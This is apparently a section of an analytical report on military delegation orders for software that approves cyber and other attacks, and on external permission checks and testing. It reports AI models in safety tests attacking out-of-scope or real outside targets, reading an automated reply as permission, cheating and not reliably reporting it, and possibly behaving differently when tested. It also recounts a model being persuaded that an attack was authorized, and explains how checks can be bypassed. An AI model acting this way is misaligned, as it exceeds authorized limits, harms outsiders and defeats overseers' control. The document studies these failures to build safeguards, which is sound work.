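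*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, September 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The Brazilian paper sets out four permission levels for AI agents in the country's navy, army and air force. In administrative work, agents have the most freedom to search and combine non-sensitive data, but they produce only reports and analyses. In strategic work, they analyse intelligence and scenarios, while general officers and the Ministry of Defence make the decisions. In operational work, they may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. In tactical work, they may give only immediate alerts and suggestions, and a human directly controls any action that affects weapon systems.

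Automatic approval is limited for tactical tasks because a bad tactical action can kill people within seconds, whereas a bad administrative report wastes time and may be corrected before anyone relies on it. Braga and colleagues also cite research in which agents built on language models became less reliable as tasks grew longer and errors accumulated. This finding supports caution about an agent that must track a threat, choose a countermeasure and carry it out, but it is weaker evidence against automating a single short approval, such as a temporary block.

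The Brazilian proposal is right about weapons but probably too strict about networks. It would let an agent suggest isolating part of a network or blocking an address, but not do either. The US Army wants IRON to take these actions automatically, and on ordinary computers they do well on the seven criteria. Supporters of the argument from speed are wrong to extend it from firewalls to weapons, because a short deadline does not reduce the harm from a mistake. Since "tactical" covers both isolating a laptop and firing a missile, the level of command is a poor guide to what a commander should automate.

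Neither side has much evidence yet. Braga and colleagues describe a concept but have not built a prototype. They propose testing one in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how often humans override the agent and how long approval takes. Those results would help a commander estimate D and give her some idea of p_a.

Eubank's command is moving in stages from the cautious position towards the permissive one. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that Eubank said none of its agents "have strayed to this point". Moving in stages is sensible if each stage involves the same kind of task, but six months of searching logs without incident is almost no evidence that an agent should approve jamming a drone.

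## Writing the delegation order: scope, limits, redlines and expiry

Once a commander has chosen a task for automatic approval, she must write a delegation order, which grants the software authority to approve and sets the scope, limits, redlines and expiry of that authority. No armed force appears to have published a standard form for one. An article on AI targeting in The Cove, an Australian Army website, ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

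A complete order has 13 parts. Some look like paperwork, but each prevents a particular mistake.

### What the software may approve

The order starts by stating the commander's post and the source of her authority, including whether her superior allows her to delegate it. If she leaves this out, the software may approve actions that nobody in her headquarters had the power to approve. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a framework for AI agents in organisations, describes a related failure called misdelegation, in which a system misreads its authority or takes it from the wrong person. For example, a system might send an email when its user had authorized only a draft.

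The order then specifies the type of task, such as "temporary disruption of a server". If the task were vaguer, such as "protecting the network", the software could approve blocking an address, wiping a laptop or attacking the intruder's own computer.

The safest way to define permitted targets is to list them individually. A commander who permits action in a place without naming the targets leaves the software to choose them. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its software then chose the specific target, apparently some propane tanks.

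The commander also has to state the permitted effects. If she lists a server but no effect, the software could approve permanently disabling it when she only wanted to interrupt it for an hour.

The permitted place or network is a boundary even for listed targets, because targets move. A truck may cross a border, and an army may transfer a program from its own server to a commercial data centre. Without a boundary, the approval would cover the target wherever it went.

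The time window sets the hours in which the software may approve actions. Suppose a commander wants to interrupt an enemy's radios during a raid at 02:00. Without a window, the software could approve the right action against the right target at 20:00, and the defenders would have six hours' warning.

Caps limit the size of a single action and the total over the life of the order. If the commander caps each disruption at 24 hours but not the number of disruptions, the software can approve a new one every day, and an effect meant to be temporary may last for weeks.

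Finally, she has to specify which sources count, how old the evidence may be and how strong it must be. Otherwise the software might accept a three-month-old photograph, or count one report twice because two agencies repeated it. If the order uses a score, it also has to define what the score measures. A score of 0.95 should mean that the facts are right in 95 of every 100 requests with that score. Even then, the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the list. If 12 servers each score exactly 0.95 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is the wrong target is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent.

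### Redlines, and how they differ from limits

Limits and redlines both stop the software from approving a request. A limit is a boundary, usually a number, a list or a time, within which the software may approve requests. The commander sets it by weighing advantages and disadvantages, and she expects that some requests beyond it should be approved. For example, she might let the software approve taking down enemy servers as long as no more than three are down at once, although a fourth could be worthwhile on the night of an offensive. Requests beyond a limit therefore usually go to a human.

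A redline forbids the software to approve an action, whatever the circumstances or confidence score. The commander uses redlines for actions she doesn't want the software to weigh case by case, such as an attack on a neutral country. Without them, the software could approve an unusual request that satisfies every limit but leads to the outcome she fears most. If there are too many redlines, however, the software will keep refusing sensible requests, and staff will look for ways around it.

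She also has to decide what happens to a request after a redline stops it. If the software may never approve isolating a field hospital's computers, a request to do so should go straight to the duty officer, who may need to act quickly. A request to attack a neutral country's server should be refused, because the duty officer has no authority to approve it either.

A redline works only if it names something the system can detect. "Refuse any target not on the vetted list" meets this requirement because the software can compare the target with the list and get a definite answer. "Avoid civilian harm" does not, because the software would have to estimate the harm and the commander would have to choose how high an estimate is too high. Her absolute prohibition would become a threshold applied to an uncertain estimate.

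Much official language on military AI is too vague for a program to check. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. The existing directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires people who authorize their use to act "with appropriate care", as the U.S. Department of War summarises it. Officers and lawyers can work with such phrases, but the commander has to translate each one into a condition that the program can check.

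| What the commander wants | A redline the software can check | Harm it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid civilian harm | Refuse any target not on the vetted list | A clinic began using a listed server yesterday |
| Keep neutral countries out of it | Refuse any system without a confirmed location in enemy territory | A server in enemy territory also runs a service abroad |
| Avoid provoking a wider war | Refuse any system on the list of nuclear and missile-warning systems | The enemy wrongly thinks that an ordinary server's failure threatens its missile warning |
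| Have a human judge each target | Refuse any target without a targeting officer's signature from the past 12 hours | The officer signed without reading the file |

Each checkable version of a redline still allows some of the harm the redline was meant to prevent. People have to address the remaining harm before the order takes effect, mainly by vetting the list carefully.

The wording also has to cover missing information. If the software can't locate a server, the rule "refuse systems in third countries" would let the request through, because nothing shows that the server is in one. The rule "refuse any system without a confirmed location in enemy territory" would block the request.

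### Escalation, lost communications, expiry and amendment

An escalation trigger is a fact that makes the software pass a request to a human, such as a low evidence score or two reports that conflict. Without triggers, the software must either refuse useful requests or approve doubtful ones. Each trigger also needs a named recipient and a deadline. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a similar arrangement in the Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026, which assigns every approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. The memo concerns getting equipment into service, so a requester may wait 30 days for an answer before notifying the Secretary's office. A tactical order would need a deadline in minutes. It would also have to specify what happens if no one answers in time, and a request to attack should then be refused.

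The order must also cover failed communications. The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim, which surfaced in June 2026, that ten drones lost their link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. It adds that the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, in which case nobody could have called it off.

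If the commander doesn't specify what the software should do when the link fails, it will follow whatever default its designer chose. For attacks, the safe choice is to stop all new approvals and let existing effects end on schedule. Software that protects a base from incoming rockets may have to keep operating, since stopping would leave the base undefended. In either case, losing the link should never give the software more authority, because an enemy can jam the link.

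An expiry date ends the software's authority without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. Without one, the software could keep approving attacks on servers that the enemy has since sold or handed to a civilian ministry. The order should expire no later than the commander's own authority. It also has to cover actions still under way when it expires, since the software could approve a 24-hour disruption an hour before expiry and leave nobody responsible for ending it.

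The last part names who may amend the order. Without it, a well-meaning technician could add a target at 03:00 because a colleague asked. Armesto and Kolb note that if every revised condition is at least as strict as the one it replaces, the software can't approve anything it couldn't approve before. The commander can therefore let a duty officer tighten the order at any hour, while only she can loosen it. Adding a target, a tool or a role never counts as tightening, even if the change comes with extra safeguards.

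A software update can also change what an order permits, even if the order's text stays the same. If a supplier retrains the model that produces the evidence score, 0.95 may no longer mean the same thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling deployed models, but the commander also needs protection from a supplier that alters one. The order should name the software version and lapse if the version changes.

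### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb express the same idea formally as a "delegation envelope", meaning the set of actions that an organisation has authorized in advance. In its simplest version:

D_t(K_t) = { a ∈ A_t : σ_t(a) ∧ ε_t(a) ∧ π_t(a) ∧ ι_t(a) }

The envelope contains every available action that meets all four conditions. The sign ∈ means "belonging to", the colon means "such that", and ∧ means "and". The small t marks the time, since any of the terms may change.

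| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D_t(K_t) | The envelope | Everything the software may approve now |
| a | One proposed action, including who does it, to what, how and when | Disrupt server 4 for six hours from 14:00 |
| A_t | All the actions available | Every disruption the unit could attempt |
| K_t | The written terms that produce the four conditions | The delegation order |
| σ_t(a) | Semantic condition: the action is the kind of thing the order describes | It interrupts the server and deletes nothing |
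| ε_t(a) | Evidentiary condition: it rests on acceptable, current evidence | The reports are recent and agree |
| π_t(a) | Procedural condition: it follows the permitted method | Staff have a plan for restoring the server |
| ι_t(a) | Institutional condition: someone with authority has permitted it | The server is on the list and the order is in force |

Armesto and Kolb illustrate this with software that rebooks an employee's travel. The software may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. Even then, it may hold a fare but not buy a ticket. It must ask a human when a request is at the boundary of these limits, and it must escalate the request or do nothing when the request is outside them.

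Software often can't be certain that a condition holds, so they add a version based on probability:

D_t^α(K_t) = { a ∈ A_t : Pr_t[σ_t(a) ∧ ε_t(a) ∧ π_t(a) ∧ ι_t(a) | h_t, K_t] ≥ α(R(a)) }

Pr_t is the probability that all four conditions hold. The upright bar means "given", and h_t is the history so far, such as earlier requests and answers. R(a) is the severity of the action. The function α converts severity into the required probability, which never falls as severity rises. In an invented example, a commander might require 0.80 for interrupting a supply server for an hour, 0.95 for interrupting it for a full day, and 0.99 for interrupting a server that carries a general's orders.

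The probability covers all four conditions together, so a request can fail the threshold even when each condition alone would pass. If each condition independently has a 98 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.98^4, or about 92 per cent, which is below a 95 per cent threshold. If the software can look up three of the conditions, only the uncertainty in the fourth remains, which is a good reason to write as much of an order as possible in lists, dates and numbers.

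Redlines don't fit easily into this version, because any threshold below 1 lets an action through if the confidence is high enough, and a redline has to hold at any level of confidence. The simplest fix is to remove the forbidden actions from A_t before calculating anything.

Armesto and Kolb describe their paper as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Both are executives at a company that develops such systems. They stress that "authorized" means only that an action follows the organisation's policy, which may be bad. For a commander, the formula is most useful as a checklist. A request with excellent evidence can still fail because nobody with authority permitted it.

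### One order and four requests

In a war between two fictional countries, one army uses 12 servers to help move its fuel and ammunition. The commander of the opposing cyber task force wants software to approve brief disruptions of those servers. Attacks on an adversary's servers are normally a poor choice for automatic approval, so her order must be very narrow. Her lawyers treat each disruption as an attack under the law of armed conflict, and her staff have checked every server for civilian users.

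| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Authority | The task force commander, under a written grant from the theatre commander that lasts seven days and allows delegation to software |
| Task type | Temporary disruption of a military server |
| Permitted targets | The 12 servers on the vetted list |
| Permitted effects | Loss of service that the task force can reverse within 24 hours, with no deletion or alteration of data |
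| Place or network | The enemy army's supply network, within enemy territory |
| Time window | Day and night from 06:00 on Monday, while a duty officer is on watch |
| Caps | At most 3 servers down at once, for up to 24 hours each; one disruption per server |
| Required evidence | A score of at least 0.95 that the server still does only the military work recorded in its file, from evidence less than six hours old |
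| Redlines | Refuse any target not on the list; refuse any third-country system and any system without a confirmed location in enemy territory |
| Escalation triggers | Doubtful or conflicting evidence goes to the duty officer; a request beyond a cap goes to the commander; no answer within 30 minutes means no |
| Failed communications | No new approvals; existing disruptions end on schedule |
| Expiry | 06:00 on Thursday, after 72 hours, by which time every disruption must have ended |
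| Amendment | The duty officer may tighten or suspend the order; only the commander may loosen it, in writing and after legal review |

At 14:00 on Monday, a team asks to disrupt server 4 for six hours. The server schedules fuel for a tank brigade. One other server is already down. The score is 0.97, the evidence is two hours old, and the staff have a plan for restoring service. The request meets every condition, so the software approves it.

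At 16:00 the team asks to disrupt a relay that carries the same brigade's messages. The score is 0.99, but the software rejects the request because the relay is in a neutral country and isn't on the list. The duty officer can't approve it either, but the team can still take the idea to the theatre commander.

A request for server 9 arrives at 22:00 with a score of only 0.91, because traffic on the server has doubled since the staff vetted it. The software passes the request to the duty officer. The traffic may have grown because the enemy is preparing an offensive or because somebody new is using the server. He asks an analyst, who finds that a relief agency has started tracking food deliveries on it, so he refuses the request.

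At 03:00 on Tuesday, the team asks to take down server 2. Its score is 0.98 and nobody doubts what it does, but three other servers are already down, so the request goes to the commander. She has to judge whether the enemy might see a fourth failure as the start of a larger attack. Because one of the three servers will be back at 05:00, she tells the team to wait.

The term on permitted effects is the weakest, because the software can check that a restoration plan exists but not that it will work. The commander relies on her staff's tests for that.

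### Can a commander build her intent into software?

No commander can fully specify her intent beforehand. Suppose the two governments announce ceasefire talks at 13:30 on Monday. The request for server 4 arrives half an hour later and still meets every condition, so the software approves it. A human officer who had heard the news would probably have called the commander first. The commander could add a clause about ceasefire talks, but the order still wouldn't cover other events she hadn't foreseen.

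One response is to build more of the commander's intent into the software. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues that asking a human to approve the final strike is too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human with few real choices. Asking for approval at every earlier step would be too slow. Their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape all the system's decisions from the start.

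The mathematics resembles a sound engineer's equaliser. A(f) describes the system's behaviour as a spectrum, in which low frequencies (f) represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum to give S(f), the system's actual behaviour. The proposal would also use fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, so that authority can shift by degrees between human and machine.

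Annett and Giordano are right about late approval, and a commander can act on their point by restricting which systems may nominate targets. The spectrum is less helpful. The article reports no test, and it uses S(f) for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the graph's caption. It also doesn't explain how an officer would turn "slow the enemy's resupply without widening the war" into a curve. Each request still needs a yes or a no, however gradually authority shifts. A larger weight can override a smaller one, so redlines would have to be fixed constraints rather than weights. Ceasefire talks will have no weight if nobody thought of them when setting the weights.

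Meaningful Human Command is an alternative that relies more on the machine's interpretation. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed "advance control directives", a kind of prior contract in which people authorize an autonomous system's future actions. Devitt modeled these on medical advance directives, in which patients state beforehand what treatment they would accept. This version is close to a delegation order. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the term more broadly and base it on mission command, with the machine in the subordinate's place.

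In a fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

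Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, the military term for independent action that serves the commander's intent. The detour is easy to defend, since waiting might have killed the soldier. But the 5 per cent figure no longer limited the vehicle once the radio failed, and the vehicle was already on its way when the commander replied, so the reply was too late to be an approval. If software that approves attacks treated a lost link the same way, an enemy could remove its limits by jamming the radio.

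The story is also weak evidence that machines can follow intent, because its writers decided that the vehicle would interpret its orders correctly. In 2020, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether the principle of commander's intent can apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues nonetheless use the story to change his answer to "yes", though they acknowledge elsewhere that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Until somebody can measure it, a commander who relies on a machine to interpret her intent can't know how much she has delegated. That may be acceptable for choosing a route to a hospital, but it is a poor basis for approving attacks.

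The objection applies less to a delegation order, because the order doesn't require a complete statement of intent. The commander describes only a small set of permitted actions, and every other request is refused or goes to a human. A request can still meet every condition and be wrong, like the one for server 4 after talks were announced. She can't list all such cases in advance, but she can limit the harm they do. Under her order, the software can have at most three supply servers down at once, for no more than a day each, and the duty officer can suspend the delegation as soon as he hears about the talks. If an error of that size during ceasefire talks would be intolerable, she should keep the approval authority herself.

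## Enforcing the limits and testing that they hold

A human subordinate ordered to attack "only the 12 servers on the list" knows that he may be court-martialed if he disobeys. Software keeps to a limit only if its design makes it do so. If the commander's staff type the list into the instructions of a language model that runs the attacks, the list becomes just one of the texts that affect the model's output, along with everything the model reads during the operation. The model may keep to the list most of the time, but if it can connect to a thirteenth server and disrupt it, the list alone can't prevent that.

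On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results on how often models ignore such limits in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the rates describe the models alone, not the products customers use. When AISI made the instructions stricter, limiting the test to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

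Written limits can also be incomplete. In July, agents in another AISI test took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not cover how they could use the live internet connection AISI had given them. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It counted 19 attempts to compromise outsiders, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Researchers traced the attempts to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate failures.

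Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, finds a similar weakness in official policy. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, he argues that DoD Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, but "nothing in the wiring guarantees" that anyone exercises it before an action is complete. He describes three gaps: a system can finish acting before anyone reviews the action, a series of harmless steps can add up to harm, and an adversary can get a model to treat a forbidden task as permitted. To close them, he would build the commander's authority into the system so that it can't act without that authority.

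### A permission check outside the model

Oktenli's example of persuasion is an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got the developer's model to treat an operation against about thirty organisations as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work. He concludes that a safeguard inside the model has the same weaknesses as the model. An adversary who can influence what the model reads can often change what it treats as permitted.

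Oktenli's remedy is to put the permission check outside the model, at the point where the model would act. In the server example, the model would submit a request naming the server, the effect and the duration, and a separate program would compare it with the delegation order. If they matched, the program would issue a permission valid only for that server, that effect and those hours. The attack tool would reject any command without one. An adversary might still convince the model that a relay in a neutral country is a fair target, but the program would deny the request because the relay's address would not be on the list. Oktenli suggests anchoring the check in hardware that the AI system doesn't control.

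AISI's simulation shows the risk of relying on a message alone for permission. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. With an external check, the attack tool would not run without a valid permission, however the model interpreted the reply.

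The main objection to an external check is that it depends on the information it receives. If the model fills in the line "current use of server: fuel scheduling", an adversary who misleads the model also corrupts the check's input. The facts therefore have to come from a source the acting system can't alter, such as the vetted list or a targeting officer's signed file. This works for an address or a date, but less well for an evidence score from another model, which an adversary may also be able to mislead.

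The check also has to be the only route to the action. A spare password in a file or an unlocked maintenance page would let a capable agent bypass it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each took control of part of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to break in, so the result measures skill rather than disobedience. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. A permission check could be misconfigured in a similar way.

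### A pause that ends in inaction

Oktenli would make the system wait a fixed time before a high-stakes action, so that someone can review it, and abort if it hasn't received authorization by then. This reverses the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the system continues unless a supervisor intervenes. An attack would therefore not go ahead if the supervisor were asleep, overloaded or cut off and didn't respond.

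The length of the pause determines how many requests the officer can answer before the system aborts them. The officer in the earlier queueing example can decide six requests an hour and receives four, so a request waits 30 minutes on average for a decision. Under the same assumptions, the chance that she decides within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/30). With a ten-minute pause, only about 28 per cent of requests would get an answer in time, and the system would abort the rest, including many that she would have approved. Raising that to 95 per cent would require a pause of about 90 minutes. Aborted requests would shorten the queue, so the real figures would be somewhat better, unless the teams resubmitted them.

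Inaction can also be unsafe, since a base under rocket fire needs its defences to keep operating. Stopping halfway can be dangerous too. A convoy that halts on a bridge because the second half of its route lacks approval may be worse off than one that never left or kept going. The pause therefore has to come before the first step that is hard to reverse, and the approval has to cover everything up to the next safe stopping point.

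### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a commander lets software approve requests to isolate an ordinary laptop for an hour at a time if it appears infected. One morning an adversary makes 40 laptops in a supply office look infected, one after another. Each request meets every condition, so the software approves all 40, and the office can no longer send ammunition to anyone. A check that examines only one action at a time can't detect their combined effect.

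Oktenli pairs his other two remedies with particular gaps, which leaves the third to deal with sequences. He would tie the system's freedom to the importance of what it touches. The system might reposition a sensor by itself, but it would need human approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. At each step, it could act, pass the decision to a human, hold or abort. This is a sensible way to set the level of approval for a single grave action, but it suits sequences poorly because none of the 40 laptops is important. It helps only when a sequence ends at something important, and even then the human may see only the last step, after the earlier ones have removed the alternatives.

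A cap on the total is a better remedy because it limits the harm without requiring anyone to predict how the harm would occur. If the software may isolate at most ten of the office's laptops at once, it stops at the eleventh request, even if no one has recognised the attack.

Caps are easy to implement incorrectly. Suppose at most three servers may be down at once, two already are, and two requests arrive in the same second. If two copies of the approver each read the total, find one free place and approve, four servers will be down. The program has to reserve the place before it approves the request. Every approver also has to use the same count, because two approvers with separate counts could allow up to six servers to be down.

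Some harmful sequences are too short for a cap to catch. An agent might take the main mail server offline for an update, redirect its mail to the backup, and then restart the backup. Each action is routine and happens only once, yet together they leave the headquarters without email. Before each action, software could calculate what would still be running afterward and refuse the action if no mail server would be. That requires an accurate map of which systems depend on which. A commander may have one for her own network but will rarely have one for an adversary's, which is another reason to keep offensive delegations small.

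### Who can make the action happen?

An external check offers little protection against anyone who can rewrite its rules. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to identify those people by separating nine kinds of authority. The table applies these to the request for server 4.

| Kind of authority | What it covers | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Asking to disrupt server 4 | The cyber team |
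| Authorization | Settling whether the rules permit such a disruption | The commander, through her order |
| Approval | Saying yes to this particular request | The automated approver |
| Command | Turning the yes into an instruction to the attack tool | A dispatch program |
| Policy decision | Checking the request against the current rules and facts | The automated approver |
| Policy update | Changing the list, the caps or the redlines | The commander, and anyone who can edit the file |
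| Veto | Blocking the request on a particular route | The duty officer or the attack tool |
| Execution | Being able to make the disruption happen, alone or with others | Found by analysis |
| Evidence | Producing, keeping or withholding the record | Whoever controls the log |

Execution authority is the important one, and an organisation chart doesn't show it. To find it, Wu and colleagues divide the system into "trust domains". Parts that share an administrator, a source of updates or a set of keys belong to the same domain, because whoever controls one can control the others. They then look for the smallest groups of domains that could cause the action. In their notation, EA(X, a) means that the group X can cause action a without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. X is a minimal group if

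EA(X, a) ∧ ∀Y ⊊ X, ¬EA(Y, a)

In words, X can cause the action, and no smaller group Y drawn from X can.

Suppose the commander requires two automated approvers, one run by her operations staff and one by her lawyers, to agree before anyone disrupts a server. If one administrator installs the updates on both approvers, he can change both sets of rules and may be able to approve any attack by himself.

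A shared administrator password can remove most of the protection a commander expects from a second approver. Suppose an adversary has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each approver. If the two are independent, he has a 0.01 per cent chance of taking over both. If he also has a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the administrator's password, which gives him control of both, his overall chance rises to about 0.51 per cent, roughly 50 times as high.

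Wu and colleagues include recovery and maintenance routes for the same reason. All three work for Havenlon, a Chinese security company, and they apply the method to the company's own protocol. The normal route to an action needs five trust domains, but a route that involves replacing a certificate, a digital proof of identity, needs only three. Their analysis also shows why a veto may protect less than it seems to. A duty officer who blocks a request in the approval queue blocks only that route, and a maintenance connection to the attack tool may remain open.

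The strongest objection is that the method finds weaknesses only in the routes that somebody has listed. If everyone has forgotten an old administrator's account, the analysis will leave it out and make the system look safer than it is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every hidden power, and they do not settle whether their protocol can be bypassed in practice. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. The method is still useful to a commander, who can start by asking who could change the list of targets alone at three in the morning. A small headquarters may not have enough staff to separate all nine kinds of authority, but it should at least make sure that the team that requests attacks can't change the order.

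### Rules of engagement as machine-checked clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the order itself into a form that machines can enforce. A planner would write a mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs with exact rules. Each rule would state a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent would get the same treatment. An officer would approve the plan by signing it cryptographically, and a separate checking mechanism would then allow, deny or escalate each act before the system performed it.

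In one fictional exercise, an uncrewed aircraft searches for survivors in mountains where it is likely to lose its link. An onboard chip stores the rules and blocks any manoeuvre that would break them, whether or not the aircraft is in contact. When the link returns, the aircraft sends back a record of its decisions and receives any cancellation of the mission. Until then, it may act only within the limits set in the plan. For selected uses of force, the weapon could fire only if separately administered checks, one for each designated officer, all passed. An unauthorized change to the model could cause the system to lose its authority.

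Wu and colleagues would look for separate administration, but the officers' checks would probably all run software from the same supplier. If that supplier can update all of them remotely, anyone who controls its update service could overrule every officer at once. Using several suppliers, or requiring each officer's staff to install updates themselves, would reduce the problem but add some expense and delay.

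A more basic objection is that an exact rule may not mean the same as the order beside it. If the order forbids flying within 500 metres of a village and the rule measures from the village centre, the aircraft may pass over the outlying houses. A lawyer who approves the paragraph without checking the measurement has approved something different from what the chip enforces. Rules about hostile intent are harder still to encode, because there may be no measurement that matches the words. The cryptographic signature could make matters worse if officers take a signed "allow" as proof that an action is lawful, when it proves only that the action met the coded conditions.

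Blycha and colleagues leave the use of their design in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they plan to compare some of its safeguards in future simulations. The approach is most promising for limits already defined by numbers, places and times.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Once the checks exist, somebody has to test whether they hold. Suppose testers submit *n* independent requests that the software ought to refuse or escalate, and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

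(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong approvals this would allow in 12,000 similar requests |
|---|---|---|
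| 30 | 10% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a commander who would find 12 wrong approvals unacceptable can't rule them out with 3,000 trials.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 4,700 trials to reach the same conclusion. If the developers repair the fault, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier trials tested different software. The new trials also need new requests, because the developers have seen the old ones and may have fixed the software only for those.

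The trials must be independent too. Testers can easily produce 3,000 requests by taking ten scenarios and changing the server numbers. If the software treats all the versions of a scenario alike, they have really run ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

Testers also have to be able to detect failures. AISI found that every model it tested had attempted to cheat, meaning that it pursued its goal by unintended or unauthorized means. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked. If testers notice only half of all failures, a clean record of *n* trials gives an upper bound of about 6/*n* on the failure rate, so they need 6,000 clean trials to support a bound that would take 3,000 if they noticed every failure.

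Much of a delegation order can be tested without statistics, because testers can try every boundary of a fixed-rule check directly. They can submit a request for a 24-hour disruption and one for a minute longer, a request against a server with no confirmed location, a request after expiry, and two requests in the same second. They can also assume that the acting system will request a forbidden target every time, so they don't need to estimate how often it would. One of the best practical reasons to put limits outside the model is that only the parts that rely on judgment, such as the evidence score, then need statistical testing.

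### Why a clean record may not last

An adversary can search for requests that make the software fail, including ones that random testing may miss. If a flaw affects one request in 100,000, a random test of 3,000 requests has about a 97 per cent chance of missing it. An adversary who finds the flaw can send that one request repeatedly, and the software will fail every time. A commander needs skilled people to search for such flaws before the adversary does. If they find nothing, she can't apply the 3/*n* formula to their attempts, because it is valid only when the trials resemble the requests that will arrive in use.

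Results can also change with the setting. Two tests of whether models stay within their scope, both published in September 2026, ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol exceeded its scope 48 per cent of the time without additional safeguards, and Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But in AISI's simulation, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol. Though both results may be correct for the situations tested, a commander who had seen only one would have wrongly predicted the other.

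Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. A model might behave better when its output suggests that it has detected a test, or it might attack more freely because it treats the targets as unreal. Anthropic reviewed four incidents with the opposite problem, in which its Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

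A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In AISI's test, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 per cent for Astra, so the oldest model's result would have been a poor guide to the newest's. The zero is also uncertain, because Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. The other two percentages would fit 48 runs per model, in which case GPT-5.5's true rate could have been as high as 6 per cent, almost the same as Sol's measured rate.

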